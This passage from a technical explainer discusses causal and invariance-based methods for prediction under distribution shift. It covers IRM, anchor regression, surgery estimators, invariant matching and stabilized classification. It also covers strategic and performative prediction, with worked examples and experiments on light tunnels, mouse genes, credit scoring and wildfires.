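In all three training environments, the probability is above one half when X2 = 1 and below one half when X2 = 0. The best yes-or-no prediction from X2 is therefore X2 itself in each of them, so it counts as invariant under IRM with 0-1 loss. This predictor also has a higher average training accuracy than one based on {1}, the only invariant subset, but its accuracy falls to 0.2 at deployment.

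A proper scoring loss, which only the true probability minimises, fixes this. With cross-entropy, the best prediction for X2 = 1 would be 0.79 in one environment and 0.61 in another, so no single w is best everywhere. IRM therefore rejects X2 but still accepts the summary that keeps only X1. The example is a good reason not to use 0-1 loss, but it is only a weak objection to IRM in practice, since Arjovsky and colleagues train with losses such as cross-entropy.

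### The penalty is weaker than the criterion

A more serious problem is that the criterion is hard to optimise directly. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. With f as the whole classifier, they minimise

Σ_e R_e(f) + λ Σ_e [d/dw R_e(w × f) at w = 1]²,

where R_e is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no outcome, f returns log-odds. The penalty asks whether multiplying all the log-odds by the same constant would lower the loss in any one environment. If not, the penalty is zero.

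In the three-feature example, a classifier is defined by eight log-odds, one for each combination of feature values, and the two hospitals impose only two equations on them. The {1,2} classifier satisfies both equations with a loss of 0.374, but a classifier that uses all three features also satisfies them, with a loss of about 0.21. It does so by being overconfident for some combinations and underconfident for others, so that the errors balance out within each hospital. However large λ is, the penalised objective is lower for this classifier than for {1,2}. If the rapid test breaks, this classifier's loss rises to about 0.66, as bad as that of the ordinary all-feature classifier. It would fail the original criterion, because the probability of disease at a given score differs between the hospitals.

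Arjovsky and colleagues note that their penalty can be zero for predictors that aren't invariant, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats the restricted version as a separate criterion with its own set of permitted predictors. Each additional environment adds equations that a predictor must satisfy. In the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that training on enough sufficiently different environments guarantees invariance in unseen environments too. The number needed grows with the number of parameters, although two or three were enough in their experiments.

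Flexible models can also fail despite a low penalty. For one family of models, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor whose penalty is close to zero. It agrees with the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data and with an ordinary classifier everywhere else. When the features shift far enough at deployment, the predictor matches the ordinary classifier on nearly every case, so it fails in the same way.

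Testing subsets has a similar weakness, as when TRAM-GCM accepts {1,2,3}. But the analyst can see that the chosen subset includes the rapid test, and can check that subset with a second test. IRM doesn't produce a short list of candidates to check.

### When a difference between two features is invariant

Even a perfect check of invariance doesn't settle whether a function is safe. In another example by Kühne and colleagues, the outcome is numerical and an unknown shift δ varies between environments:

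- X1 = Y + δ + noise
- X2 = δ + noise

Y and both noise terms have variance 1. X1 is like a sensor that measures Y but drifts with temperature, and X2 is like a reference sensor that measures only the drift.

X1 is an intervened child of Y, and X2 alone carries no information about Y, so the invariant subsets are the empty set and {2}, both with a mean squared error of 1. But subtracting the reference reading X2 from X1 cancels the drift and leaves Y plus noise of variance 2. The best predictor based on this difference is (X1 − X2)/3, which has a mean squared error of 2/3 in every training environment. This predictor passes IRM's criterion, and its errors have the same distribution everywhere.

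Now suppose X1 breaks and returns pure noise with variance 1, while X2 still drifts. The prediction then contains only noise and drift, and its error is 1 + (2 + δ²)/9. This is 1.22 with no drift and 2.22 with a drift of 3, compared with 1 for the empty set.

Kühne and colleagues use this example to argue for subsets, because the function relies on X1 and X2 shifting together, which the training data can't guarantee. But the function becomes the worse choice only after a fairly large change. If both sensors keep working and their drifts differ by Δ, the error is 2/3 + Δ²/9, which stays below 1 until Δ exceeds about 1.7. An engineer who knows that both sensors sit in the same housing would be right to subtract one reading from the other.

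Some invariant functions don't rely on a joint shift. In the earlier example with two competing frontiers, {1} and {2,3}, only X2's mechanism can change, and the difference X3 − X2 doesn't depend on that mechanism. A regression on X1 and X3 − X2 has an error of 3/(3a² + 4), where a is the effect of Y on X1. At the value of a where both frontiers have an error of 0.75, the regression's error is 0.60. Subset selection can't find this regression because the regression uses all three features, and the set {1,2,3} isn't invariant.

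### Anchor regression and shifts of bounded size

If the analyst can say how large the shifts at deployment might be, full invariance is often more protection than necessary. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise for numerical outcomes and linear models. The "anchor" is a variable that nothing else in the model affects and that makes the data vary, such as the environment label. With environments as anchors, the method chooses the regression coefficients that minimise

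(average squared residual within environments) + γ × (average squared environment mean),

where the first part measures residuals from their own environment's mean. With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on differences between environments.

By the main theorem, this quantity equals the worst-case mean squared error over shifts in the directions that the training environments moved in, up to √γ times as large. For example, setting γ = 9 guards against shifts up to three times as large as those in training.

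Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a feature X, an outcome Y and a hidden common cause H:

- X = shift + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

The shift is +1 or −1 in training, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1. Least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67, because H tends to be high when X is high. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. The table shows the mean squared errors these equations imply at deployment.

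| Shift in X at deployment | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | True causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 (√5) | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal effect has the same error everywhere, but it is the best of the three only for shifts above about 3.5.

The guarantee covers only the directions of shift seen in training. In the example with two sensors, both always drift together, so anchor regression with a very large γ gives (X1 − X2)/3. This function handles any common drift but fails when X1 breaks by itself.

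Anchor regression also allows the environment to affect Y directly or through a hidden cause of Y. Then there may be no invariant subset, and stabilized classification might reject every subset. Anchor regression is therefore the better choice when new environments are similar in kind to the old ones, the size of the shifts has a credible limit, and the relationships are roughly linear. It is a poor choice if a feature can become useless or somebody can set it at will. Bühlmann describes a nonlinear version that accepts any regression method, including random forests, but the theorem above covers squared error in linear models and doesn't carry over to cross-entropy.

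### Surgery on the causal graph

An unstable feature can still help interpret a stable one. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. The data don't record who smokes, and prescribing habits differ between hospitals.

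Aspirin use is a collider between the hospital and smoking, so including it opens a path from the hospital to cancer. Including chest pain opens the same path, because pain is a descendant of aspirin use. The only invariant subset is the empty set.

Yet two things are the same in every hospital: how common cancer is, and how likely pain is given cancer and aspirin. The "surgery estimator" combines them:

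P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

The notation do(aspirin) means treating aspirin use as if someone had assigned it regardless of smoking, which removes the arrows into aspirin from the graph. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. Aspirin halves both rates. For a patient without pain, the formula gives a 2.4% chance of cancer if the patient takes no aspirin and 6.6% if the patient does, because aspirin may be masking the pain. Aspirin users are often smokers, but the formula leaves this out because the link between aspirin and smoking depends on the hospital.

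The method needs a causal graph, including a list of the mechanisms that may change. It searches for surgery predictors that can be computed from the available data, and picks the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data. Every invariant subset that can be read off the graph corresponds to a surgery predictor, so the method succeeds in strictly more problems than subset selection. It can even help when the mechanism of Y itself changes. It doesn't need several environments, because it uses the graph to identify invariant predictors, whereas stabilized classification uses invariance tests.

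Picking by training loss can go wrong, however. Kühne and colleagues construct a case where Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability:

- X2 is a switch that depends on Y in a way that differs between environments.
- If X2 = 1, X1 shows whether Y is at least 0. If X2 = 0, X1 is a coin flip.

The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always outputs 0 and has a mean squared error of 2/3. The surgery predictor also outputs 0 when the switch is off. When the switch is on, the surgery predictor outputs ½ if X1 = 1 and −1 if X1 = 0.

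| Environment | Surgery predictor | Stable blanket |
|---|---|---|
| training (switch usually on for Y = ±1, usually off for Y = 0) | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| switch on only when Y = 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| switch always off | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The surgery method selects its predictor for its low training error and gets a worst case of 3/4 instead of 2/3. In the second environment, X1 is readable only when Y = 0, and the correct answer there is 0 anyway.

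The loss in the worst case is small and the gain in training is large, but the ranking can reverse. The earlier example with a fair coin has the same graph, and there the surgery predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. The two approaches agree when every variable is measured and no unchanged child of Y lies downstream of an intervened child. In the three-feature example, both give {1,2}.

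### Invariant matching

If the mechanism of Y changes, no subset is invariant in general, but the way Y affects a test may still be stable. Goddard, Du and Xiang (2024), in *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data*, use this for yes-or-no outcomes. They rely on a formula that uses a feature X_k and a set S of other features. Among cases with the same values of the features in S, let m_e be the average of X_k in environment e, and let h₁ and h₀ be its averages among the cases with Y = 1 and with Y = 0. The probability of Y = 1 for these cases is then

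(m_e − h₀) / (h₁ − h₀).

The method requires h₁ and h₀ to be the same in every environment, while m_e and the probability may vary.

In the three-feature example, the blood test is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without. Suppose exposure becomes less dangerous at a new hospital, and 56% of its exposed patients test positive. The disease rate among exposed patients must then be (0.56 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, down from 0.8 in training. The {1} classifier would still predict 0.8. The hospital can calculate the new rate from who was exposed and who tested positive, without knowing who has the disease.

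The formula gives a rate for each group and doesn't use a patient's own test result. Bayes' rule can combine the group's rate with that result. If the rate is 0.6, an exposed patient with a positive blood test has an 86% chance of disease.

A sufficient condition is that X_k is a child of Y whose average depends on its parents in the same way in every environment, and that S contains X_k's other parents and no descendants of X_k. The analyst doesn't need to know which features qualify, because Goddard and colleagues' algorithm tests every pair of a feature k and a set S for whether h₀ and h₁ are each the same across the training environments. It then drops the pairs that predict poorly, using the bootstrap cut-off from stabilized regression, and averages the rest. In simulations where both the coefficients and the form of Y's mechanism changed, the algorithm predicted well in the new environment,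 while logistic regression and an adaptation of ICP did not.

The method needs a batch of unlabelled cases from the new environment, so it can't help with the first patient there. Small batches also give noisy estimates. With 100 exposed patients, the estimated disease rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies the error in the share of positive tests. The search is also larger, because seven features give 448 pairs, compared with 128 subsets. Goddard and colleagues also warn that nonlinear versions of their test may accept pairs that aren't invariant.

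### Audits, measurements and pixels

Kühne and colleagues also give practical reasons for choosing subsets. A lender can show a regulator that its classifier doesn't use a prohibited feature by listing the features it uses. It can't do this with a function of all the features, even one that hardly depends on the prohibited feature. Individual predictions are also easier to explain when the classifier uses a subset. And a hospital that uses {1,2} can stop running the rapid test, whereas an invariant function may continue to need every measurement. Averaging weakens this advantage somewhat, since the hospital has to measure every feature that appears in any of the kept subsets.

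These arguments assume that each feature means something by itself, which isn't true of pixels, since a cow can appear anywhere in an image. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causal relationships hold between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels, so there is no reason to expect an invariant subset of pixels. The numerical vectors that language models compute from text have the same problem.

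Subset selection can fail with as few as two features. Let C be a stable cause of Y and D an unstable effect, and suppose the data contain only C + D and C − D. Each feature contains D, so neither is safe to use, and a classifier given both can recover D exactly. A method that learns functions can recover C by averaging the two features, which subset selection can't do.

Arjovsky and colleagues test IRM on classifying coloured images of handwritten digits as below five or not. They deliberately mislabel 25% of the images, so no classifier can exceed 75% accuracy from shape alone. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training gives 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gives 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of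 a network given only greyscale images.

Subset selection can't work directly on these pixels. It could solve the problem if another model first reduced each image to two features, the digit and its colour, because only the digit is invariant. But somebody would have to think of those features in advance, and the model that extracts them would have to work in every environment.

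## Does the classifier hold up when people react to it?

People who know how a classifier works tend to change whichever features it rewards, so the choice of classifier affects the data it will later classify. Kühne and colleagues call this situation a prediction-intervention game and proposed stabilized classification for it. Other changes in the data, such as those caused by a broken testing device in a hospital, happen regardless of which classifier is used.

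In the game, a leader, such as an insurer, publishes a classifier f. A follower, such as a customer, studies or queries f and then intervenes on some of the features. The leader knows which features the follower can change but may not know what the follower wants. The follower can't change the mechanism that determines the outcome, but can change the outcome by changing one of its causes, such as a car's safety equipment.

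Each possible intervention creates an environment e. Let V_e(f) be the follower's payoff in that environment and R_e(f) the leader's expected loss. The follower picks an environment that maximises V_e(f), and the leader looks for the f that minimises

max R_e(f), over all e that maximise V_e(f).

The "max" matters only if several environments are equally good for the follower, in which case the leader assumes the worst of them.

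For example, suppose employees must take the tests from the three-feature example before returning to work, and they want a low predicted probability of disease. Half of them have been exposed. They can dilute the sample for the rapid test, which makes the result negative for everyone. With the all-feature classifier, this lowers the average prediction from 0.50 to 0.27, although half of the employees still have the disease. The classifier's loss rises from 0.192 to 0.639 nats. With the {1,2} classifier, diluting the sample doesn't lower the average prediction. Employees can lower it only by avoiding exposure, which also prevents disease.

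The game has a single follower, whereas many people react to the classifier separately. Kühne and colleagues show that the result for the leader is the same whether each person chooses the best values for their own features or one follower sets those features' mechanisms for everyone.

### Strategic classification and performative prediction

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied a similar game in which both players know what it costs to change each feature. The leader accepts or rejects each applicant. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so a rejected applicant will change their features to get accepted if the change costs less than 2.

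Their example is a school that selects students by the number of books in their home, which correlates with success at school. Suppose the school wants students from homes with at least 100 books, and a book costs 0.04. Families will buy up to 49 books to get in, so the school should require 149. Then only families that started with at least 100 get in. But this only works if the school knows the cost. If a book costs 0.02, families will buy up to 99, and the same requirement lets in everyone who started with at least 50.

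Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy by the applicant's original features, so in their model a change never improves the true outcome. That assumption fits an applicant who buys books and never reads them, but not one who installs safety equipment, which can reduce the actual risk. Kühne and colleagues use a causal model to determine which changes affect the outcome, and their guarantees hold even if the leader doesn't know applicants' costs of changing their features.

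In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) take a more general approach that doesn't specify why the data change in response to the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and evaluate the model by its expected loss on D(θ). They mainly study retraining, where the leader deploys a model, collects the new data, fits a new model and repeats. If the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, and D(θ) doesn't change too much when θ changes, retraining converges to a stable model, one that is optimal for the data that result from deploying it.

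A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is 1 or −1 and the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so when ε is positive, a higher prediction makes the outcome more likely. If μ and ε are both 0.2, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. The average squared error is 0.188 at θ = 0.25 but 0.183 at θ = 1/3, because more extreme predictions make the outcomes more predictable.

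Retraining requires the leader to see how people respond to each model, but in the prediction-intervention game the leader has to choose before seeing any response. This is realistic when replacing a model is slow. Lenders can take years to adopt a new credit score, according to a senior director at the credit bureau TransUnion cited in American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*.

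### Why the stable blanket beats the parents

A common recommendation for such settings is to predict only from the parents of the outcome, so that people can change the prediction about them only by changing something that affects the outcome. The stable blanket, which adds the reliable effects, predicts at least as well in every environment. But it may not do better in the game, because the follower may respond differently to the two classifiers.

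Kühne and colleagues prove that the leader's loss in the game is never higher with the stable blanket than with the parents if the follower has one of two goals:

- **Harming the leader.** The follower maximises the leader's loss, so V_e(f) = R_e(f).
- **Changing the prediction at a cost.** The follower maximises V_e(f) = E_e[α + βf(X) − c_e(X)]. Here α and β are any fixed numbers, and the cost c_e doesn't depend on the classifier. A negative β means that the follower wants low predictions, as an insurance customer does.

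If the follower is hostile, the leader faces the worst case for whichever classifier it chose. The stable blanket's loss is no higher than the parents' in any environment, so its worst-case loss is no higher either.

For a follower who wants to change the prediction, the proof uses the fact that both sets are invariant. Both classifiers therefore predict the true probability of "yes" given their features, whatever the follower does. Averaging these probabilities over everyone in environment e gives the overall rate of "yes":

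E_e[f_PA(X)] = E_e[Y] = E_e[f_SB(X)].

The follower's payoff is therefore α + βE_e[Y] − E_e[c_e(X)] under either classifier, so the same environments are best for the follower in both cases. In each of these environments, the stable blanket's loss is no higher than the parents'.

### Followers with other goals

The parents can be the better choice if the follower's payoff isn't linear in the prediction. Kühne and colleagues give an example that fits a disease prevention programme. The follower decides whether everyone joins. The programme lowers the probability of disease from 1/2 to 1/3 and includes a perfect test for the disease. X1 records whether a person is in the programme, and X2 is the test result, which is 0 for everyone outside the programme. X1 is the only parent of the disease, and the stable blanket is {1,2}.

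The follower wants to minimise the average squared prediction, so high predictions count disproportionately. The leader's loss is the Brier score.

| Classifier | Average squared prediction without / with programme | Brier score without / with programme | Follower's choice | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parents {1} | 1/4 / 1/9 | 1/4 / 2/9 | join | 2/9 |
| stable blanket {1,2} | 1/4 / 1/3 | 1/4 / 0 | don't join | 1/4 |

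With the parents, joining lowers everyone's prediction from 1/2 to 1/3. With the stable blanket, joining would give a third of the people a prediction of 1 and the rest 0, which is worse for this follower. The follower therefore stays out, so the leader never gets the test results that would have made its predictions perfect.

The difference between 2/9 and 1/4 is small, and few real followers care about squared predictions, but the same reversal can happen with a cut-off, which is much more common. Suppose people qualify for a benefit if their prediction is at most 1/2, the follower wants as many as possible to qualify, and the programme pays a small bonus for joining. If the classifier uses the parents, everyone qualifies whether or not the follower joins, so the follower joins for the bonus. If it uses the stable blanket, joining would disqualify a third of the people, so the follower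 stays out. Many decisions about loans or insurance depend on which side of a cut-off the prediction falls, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

A leader who doesn't know the follower's goal can instead minimise the worst-case loss over all possible interventions. The loss in the game can't exceed this worst case, but planning for it may be too cautious. In the earlier example with two drifting sensors, suppose the drift is −1 and the follower can either break the first sensor or leave it alone. The predictor based on the difference between the sensors has an error of 2/3 if both work and 4/3 if the first breaks. The stable blanket is empty and its error is 1 in both cases, so its worst case is better. But if the follower wants low predictions, it will leave the sensor alone, because breaking it raises the average prediction from 0 to 1/3. The difference predictor then does better.

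### Rented credit histories

Credit scoring is a real example of this game. The score developer is the leader, and applicants who pay to appear on a stranger's credit card account are the followers. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a US Federal Reserve study, estimates that this practice moves up to 28% of subprime and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a better category. The researchers added one imaginary account to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003 and recalculated everyone's score with a model built to resemble commercial ones. The account was about 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

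These figures are close to an upper bound, since Avery and colleagues chose an excellent account. They also didn't measure how many people rent accounts, which is hard to tell from credit records. The effect varies widely between borrowers. About half of subprime borrowers with at most two accounts of their own moved up, but only 8% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did.

One defence against rented accounts is to ignore all accounts that belong to someone else. Avery and colleagues tested this by refitting their model without them. To measure accuracy, they compared the shares of bad and good borrowers who score below each possible cut-off, and took the largest gap between the two. Removing the accounts barely changed this gap overall, from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points, but reduced it from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with at most two accounts of their own. Genuine shared accounts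 are therefore most informative for the same borrowers who gain most from renting an account.

US law made it harder to exclude these accounts. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to consider accounts that applicants share with their spouses, partly because many women couldn't get credit when joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. Credit records usually don't show which users are spouses, so a model can't keep the spouses' accounts and drop the rest.

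FICO decided to exclude all such accounts after major lenders complained about companies that sold access to them, American Banker reported. When it reversed that decision, FICO said its new formula would still substantially reduce the effect of tampering, and estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate users of someone else's card. TransUnion's risk model already ignored these accounts.

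An invariance test on the 2003 records would probably not have revealed the problem, because the companies that rent out accounts only began to appear in 2007. The theorem assumes that the leader knows which features people can manipulate, whereas stabilized classification has to learn this from past environments.

### What happened in simulated games?

Kühne and colleagues simulated the game using the earlier five-feature graph. In terms of the hospital example, the follower can shift exposure and the rapid test by at most b in either direction. Neural networks set the shift for each case, using only information available at that point. The follower either maximises the leader's squared error or minimises the average prediction. The leader predicts from the parents, the stable blanket or all five features.

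In the linear version, the leader uses the exact regressions implied by the model, so there is no estimation error. The follower can't affect the error of the predictors that use only the parents (0.160) or the stable blanket (0.083). The all-feature predictor is the most accurate when b is small, but its error rises sharply as b grows. With b = 1, a hostile follower can raise that error at least as much as the earlier shift of every rapid test result by 1, which raised it from 0.016 to 0.345.

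In the nonlinear version, the leader has to learn the relationships from 50,000 training cases. The stable blanket again does better than the parents, and both are much more stable than the all-feature predictor. But their errors now rise slightly with b. For an invariant set, the squared error of the fitted model has two parts:

error of the fitted model = error of the ideal model + average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

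The follower can increase the second part by moving cases to where the fitted model is most wrong. Suppose an insurer has records of only a few cars with five safety devices, and by chance none of their owners filed a claim. The fitted model may then predict almost no risk for such cars. Customers who discover this will install a fifth device for the discount, even if it hardly makes the car safer. Safety equipment does affect claims, so restricting the model to causal features doesn't prevent this.

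For the parents, the ideal model's error is 0.16 whatever the follower does, so the entire rise in error between b = 0.25 and b = 1 comes from estimation error. For the stable blanket, about 80% of the rise occurs because the follower lowers exposure in most cases, which moves the outcome into a range where the blood test is less informative. Even a perfectly fitted model would have a higher error there.

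More training data reduces only the estimation error. Kühne and colleagues varied the training sample from 1,000 to 50,000 cases. With more data, the errors of the predictors using the parents or the stable blanket depended less on b, while the predictor using all features remained sensitive to it. They also replaced the single follower with individuals who each chose their own shifts, and the results were almost identical.

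These simulations test the theory, not stabilized classification itself. The outcomes are numerical, and the leader already knows the correct sets of features.

### When people's reactions link features in new ways

People may decide how to change one feature after looking at another, which adds an arrow to the causal graph that wasn't there in training. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same if the new arrows don't create a loop and people don't base the change on Y or a forbidden descendant, unless that variable already influenced the feature in training. In the simulations, letting the follower's shift of the rapid test depend on exposure and the blood test made no qualitative difference.

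People's reactions do matter if they respond to a forbidden feature by changing one that the classifier uses. In the earlier example, eating beforehand distorts the blood test, and hospitals give different instructions about fasting. The stable blanket then consists of exposure, the blood test and whether the patient has eaten. Suppose patients learn their rapid test result before the blood test, and those who test positive eat to distort it, while those who test negative fast.

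Whether a patient has eaten now reveals the result of the rapid test, whose accuracy depends on the hospital. Before the blood test, an exposed patient who has fasted has a 17% chance of disease at hospital A and a 41% chance at hospital B. In the training data, the chance was 80% at both hospitals, whether or not the patient had eaten. The feature set is no longer invariant, even though the classifier doesn't use the rapid test directly. Eating and the blood test are now both downstream of the rapid test, so exposure is the only feature left in the stable blanket.

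The same problem arises if people already know the outcome when they change a feature. For example, if patients who know they have the disease eat before the blood test, eating becomes an intervened child of the disease.

The two conditions are plausible when people make all their changes before they see any consequences, as when they prepare a single loan application. They are less plausible when people can change one feature, see how the system responds and then change another. If the new behaviour begins only after deployment, the analyst can't tell from training data which case applies, and has to consider what people will know when they set each changeable feature the classifier uses.

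## What have experiments shown?

Few tests of stabilized classification have been published. Kühne and colleagues tested the method on real measurements from a box of lamps and light sensors, and it worked as intended. Other evidence comes from stabilized regression, ICP, and comparisons between causal features and all features. In the largest of those comparisons, classifiers that used every available feature did best, even in new settings.

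### Simulated systems with known answers

Pfister and colleagues tested stabilized regression on 1,000 randomly generated linear systems. Each system has ten features and a numerical outcome, linked by a random graph in which each variable has at most four parents. Every environment shifts the averages of four features by random amounts. The method learns from five environments with 250 cases each, then predicts the outcome in ten new environments.

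The noise in every variable has a standard deviation of 0.5. Shifts have an average size of 0.5 (one standard deviation of the noise) in training and 5 (ten standard deviations) in the new environments.

In 542 of the systems, the stable blanket is the same as the Markov blanket, so dropping informative features can't help. All the methods did about equally well there, except instrumental variables regression, which was slightly worse. Searching for invariant subsets therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, when it wasn't needed. In the other 458 systems, some informative features are unstable. Ordinary least squares, the lasso (linear regression with an l1 penalty) and anchor regression did not generalize to the new environments. Stabilized regression did, with lower errors than instrumental variables regression.

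The true graph is known in the simulations, so they also show whether the method finds the right features. In 386 systems, both the stable and the non-stable blanket contain at least one feature. Stabilized regression ranked the features of the stable blanket higher than any competitor did. The difference between a feature's importance with and without the invariance test best identified the features of the non-stable blanket.

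A second simulation had 1,000 features but only 500 training cases, 100 from each of five environments. The shifts affected only children of the outcome. Stabilized regression first screened the features down to ten. It again predicted well, both in the 643 systems where the two blankets coincide and in the 357 where they differ, and it beat instrumental variables regression by a wider margin than before. Screening evidently didn't discard needed features often enough to spoil the predictions.

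These systems satisfy the method's assumptions. They are linear and have no hidden common causes, the outcome's mechanism never changes, and the features that shift at deployment also shift in training. The shifts at deployment are also so large that relying on an unstable feature is bound to make predictions much worse. The results don't show how large a shift has to be before the method helps.

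### Genes in mouse livers

The mouse study by Pfister and colleagues covered 57 inbred strains, with high-fat and low-fat diets as environments. One dataset contains the protein levels of 3,939 genes in 315 liver samples. The researchers searched for genes that predict the cholesterol gene Hmgcs1 and set the selection threshold so that they would expect at most one false selection.

The data include 15 other genes from the cholesterol pathway, and ten of these are among the 19 genes the researchers labelled in their plot of the results. Of the other nine labelled genes, three belong to adjacent pathways, three are more loosely connected to cholesterol, and three have no clear connection. One of the last three, Nnt, appears in many studies of these mice because some of them carry a mutation with large effects, so it may well be a false lead.

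A broader benchmark used seven pathways. Each gene in a pathway served as the outcome in turn, and the researchers counted how many other genes from the pathway each method ranked highly before making ten mistakes. For the ribosome pathway, with gene activity measured through RNA, stabilized regression beat all competitors. In most other cases it did at least as well, and often better. Its advantage was less clear on protein data, where simply ranking genes by correlation with the outcome often worked very well.

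The benchmark measures how well a method finds related genes. It doesn't test how well the method predicts in a new environment, because there were only two diets and the method trained on both. Genes in the same pathway also aren't necessarily stable predictors of each other, so the benchmark is only an approximate test of stability.

### A light tunnel with seven features

Kühne and colleagues' simulated games gave the leader the correct feature sets. In their experiment with a computer-controlled tunnel, stabilized classification had to find these sets, which is closer to the intended use. The tunnel has a coloured lamp and three pairs of sensors, and each pair measures infrared and visible light. The outcome is "yes" if the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The seven features are the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the readings of the second and third pairs of sensors.

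Once the outcome is known, the computer changes the conditions at the third pair of sensors. If the outcome is "yes", it may switch on a small infrared lamp above them and rotate a polarizing filter, by amounts that depend on the environment.

| Environment | Infrared lamp if "yes" | Filter rotation if "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| training 1 | off | 0° |
| training 2 | brightness 20 | 50° |
| training 3 | brightness 8 | 20° |
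| reference environment for deployment | brightness 12 | 30° |

The infrared lamp raises the third infrared reading, and the filter lowers both readings of the third pair. In training, their combined effect made a high infrared reading a strong sign of a "yes". Another combination could weaken or reverse that link. The third pair of sensors therefore plays the same role as the rapid test in the three-feature example.

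The lamp's colours have the same distribution in every environment, and the computer's changes don't affect the second pair of sensors, so all 32 subsets of these five features are invariant by design. The other 96 subsets contain at least one sensor from the third pair. To succeed, the invariance test had to reject any of these 96 that predicted better than the invariant ones.

With 10,000 cases from each training environment and both significance levels at 0.05, exactly one subset of features passed both stages. It contained the three colours and the second pair of sensors, leaving out only the two sensors that the computer had manipulated. Because only one subset passed, there was nothing to average, and the rule that picks the most predictive invariant subset would have chosen the same features. The experiment therefore tested the selection step but not the averaging.

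### A result that contradicted the graph

The makers of the tunnel publish a partial causal graph. Taken literally, it implies that the sensors share no causes except the lamp's settings. The stable blanket would then contain only the three colours, and the second pair of sensors would add no information about the outcome.

Kühne and colleagues tested whether readings at different positions were independent given the colours, and the tests rejected independence in most of the training environments and in the pooled data. They suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. If the background is slightly brighter, all the sensors read higher, so a high reading at the second position makes it more likely that the first sensor exceeded 12,500. When this hidden cause is added to the graph, the stable blanket consists of exactly the five features that the method selected.

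The researchers proposed the hidden cause to explain the same data, so the match with the revised graph is not independent confirmation. The prediction errors are better evidence. In the reference environment, a classifier that used only the colours was less accurate than one that also used the second pair of sensors, which an analyst who trusted the published graph would have left out.

The researchers then tested the classifiers against a follower who wanted the lowest possible average prediction. For each classifier, the follower tried the available environments on 500 cases and chose the one with the lowest average prediction, and the researchers measured the classifier's error on another 500. They compared stabilized classification with four random forests that used hand-chosen features. The follower strongly influenced only the forest with all seven features, which did worst when the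 follower had many environments to choose from. With at least five environments, stabilized classification tied for the lowest squared error with the forest that used the same five features, chosen by hand.

In the reported results, the follower could choose from at most the 24 environments closest to the reference, out of 49 possible ones. These include only the mildest reversals of the training pattern, in which the lamp or the filter responds to a "no" instead of a "yes". The all-feature forest might therefore do even worse if the follower could choose from all 49.

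The conditions also favoured stabilized classification. There were 30,000 training cases and only seven features, the training environments differed sharply, and the features that changed in training were the same ones that the follower could change later. There are no results for smaller samples, and the comparison doesn't include IRM or other methods that learn invariant functions. A single selection on a single device also can't show how often the procedure would choose an unstable subset.

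### Storm clouds over wildfires

An earlier study by Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues applied ICP to a yes-or-no outcome in observational data, where the true causes were unknown. They wanted to know why some wildfires produce storm clouds, whose winds and lightning can spread the fire. They had 28 candidate causes, including heat, humidity, wind, vegetation and altitude, and used the fire's location and starting date as the environment.

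With 28 features there are about 268 million subsets, so the experiment used a greedy search. The search starts with all 28 features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the highest p-value in the invariance test. It stops when the p-value falls below 0.05. The search takes at most 405 tests.

The search left six features: surface heat flux, low-altitude humidity, one component of the high-altitude wind, infrared emissions, the energy available for rising air, and ground elevation. The researchers consider these plausible given what meteorologists know about the clouds.

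To check the result, the researchers held out one region at a time and predicted its fires from those in the other regions. As the search removed features, average accuracy in the held-out regions barely fell, and it varied less from region to region. Accuracy fell more when they held out random fires instead, as expected if the removed features captured associations specific to particular regions. The check is not fully independent, because the search had already used the same fires and their locations to decide which features to remove.

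A more thorough search, which tested all 232 subsets of 11 features that contained at least eight of them, was less conclusive. Sixty subsets passed, but they had no feature in common, so ICP reported no causes. Defining sets didn't help much, since they left 45 candidate sets of causes. The researchers attribute this to strong dependence among the features.

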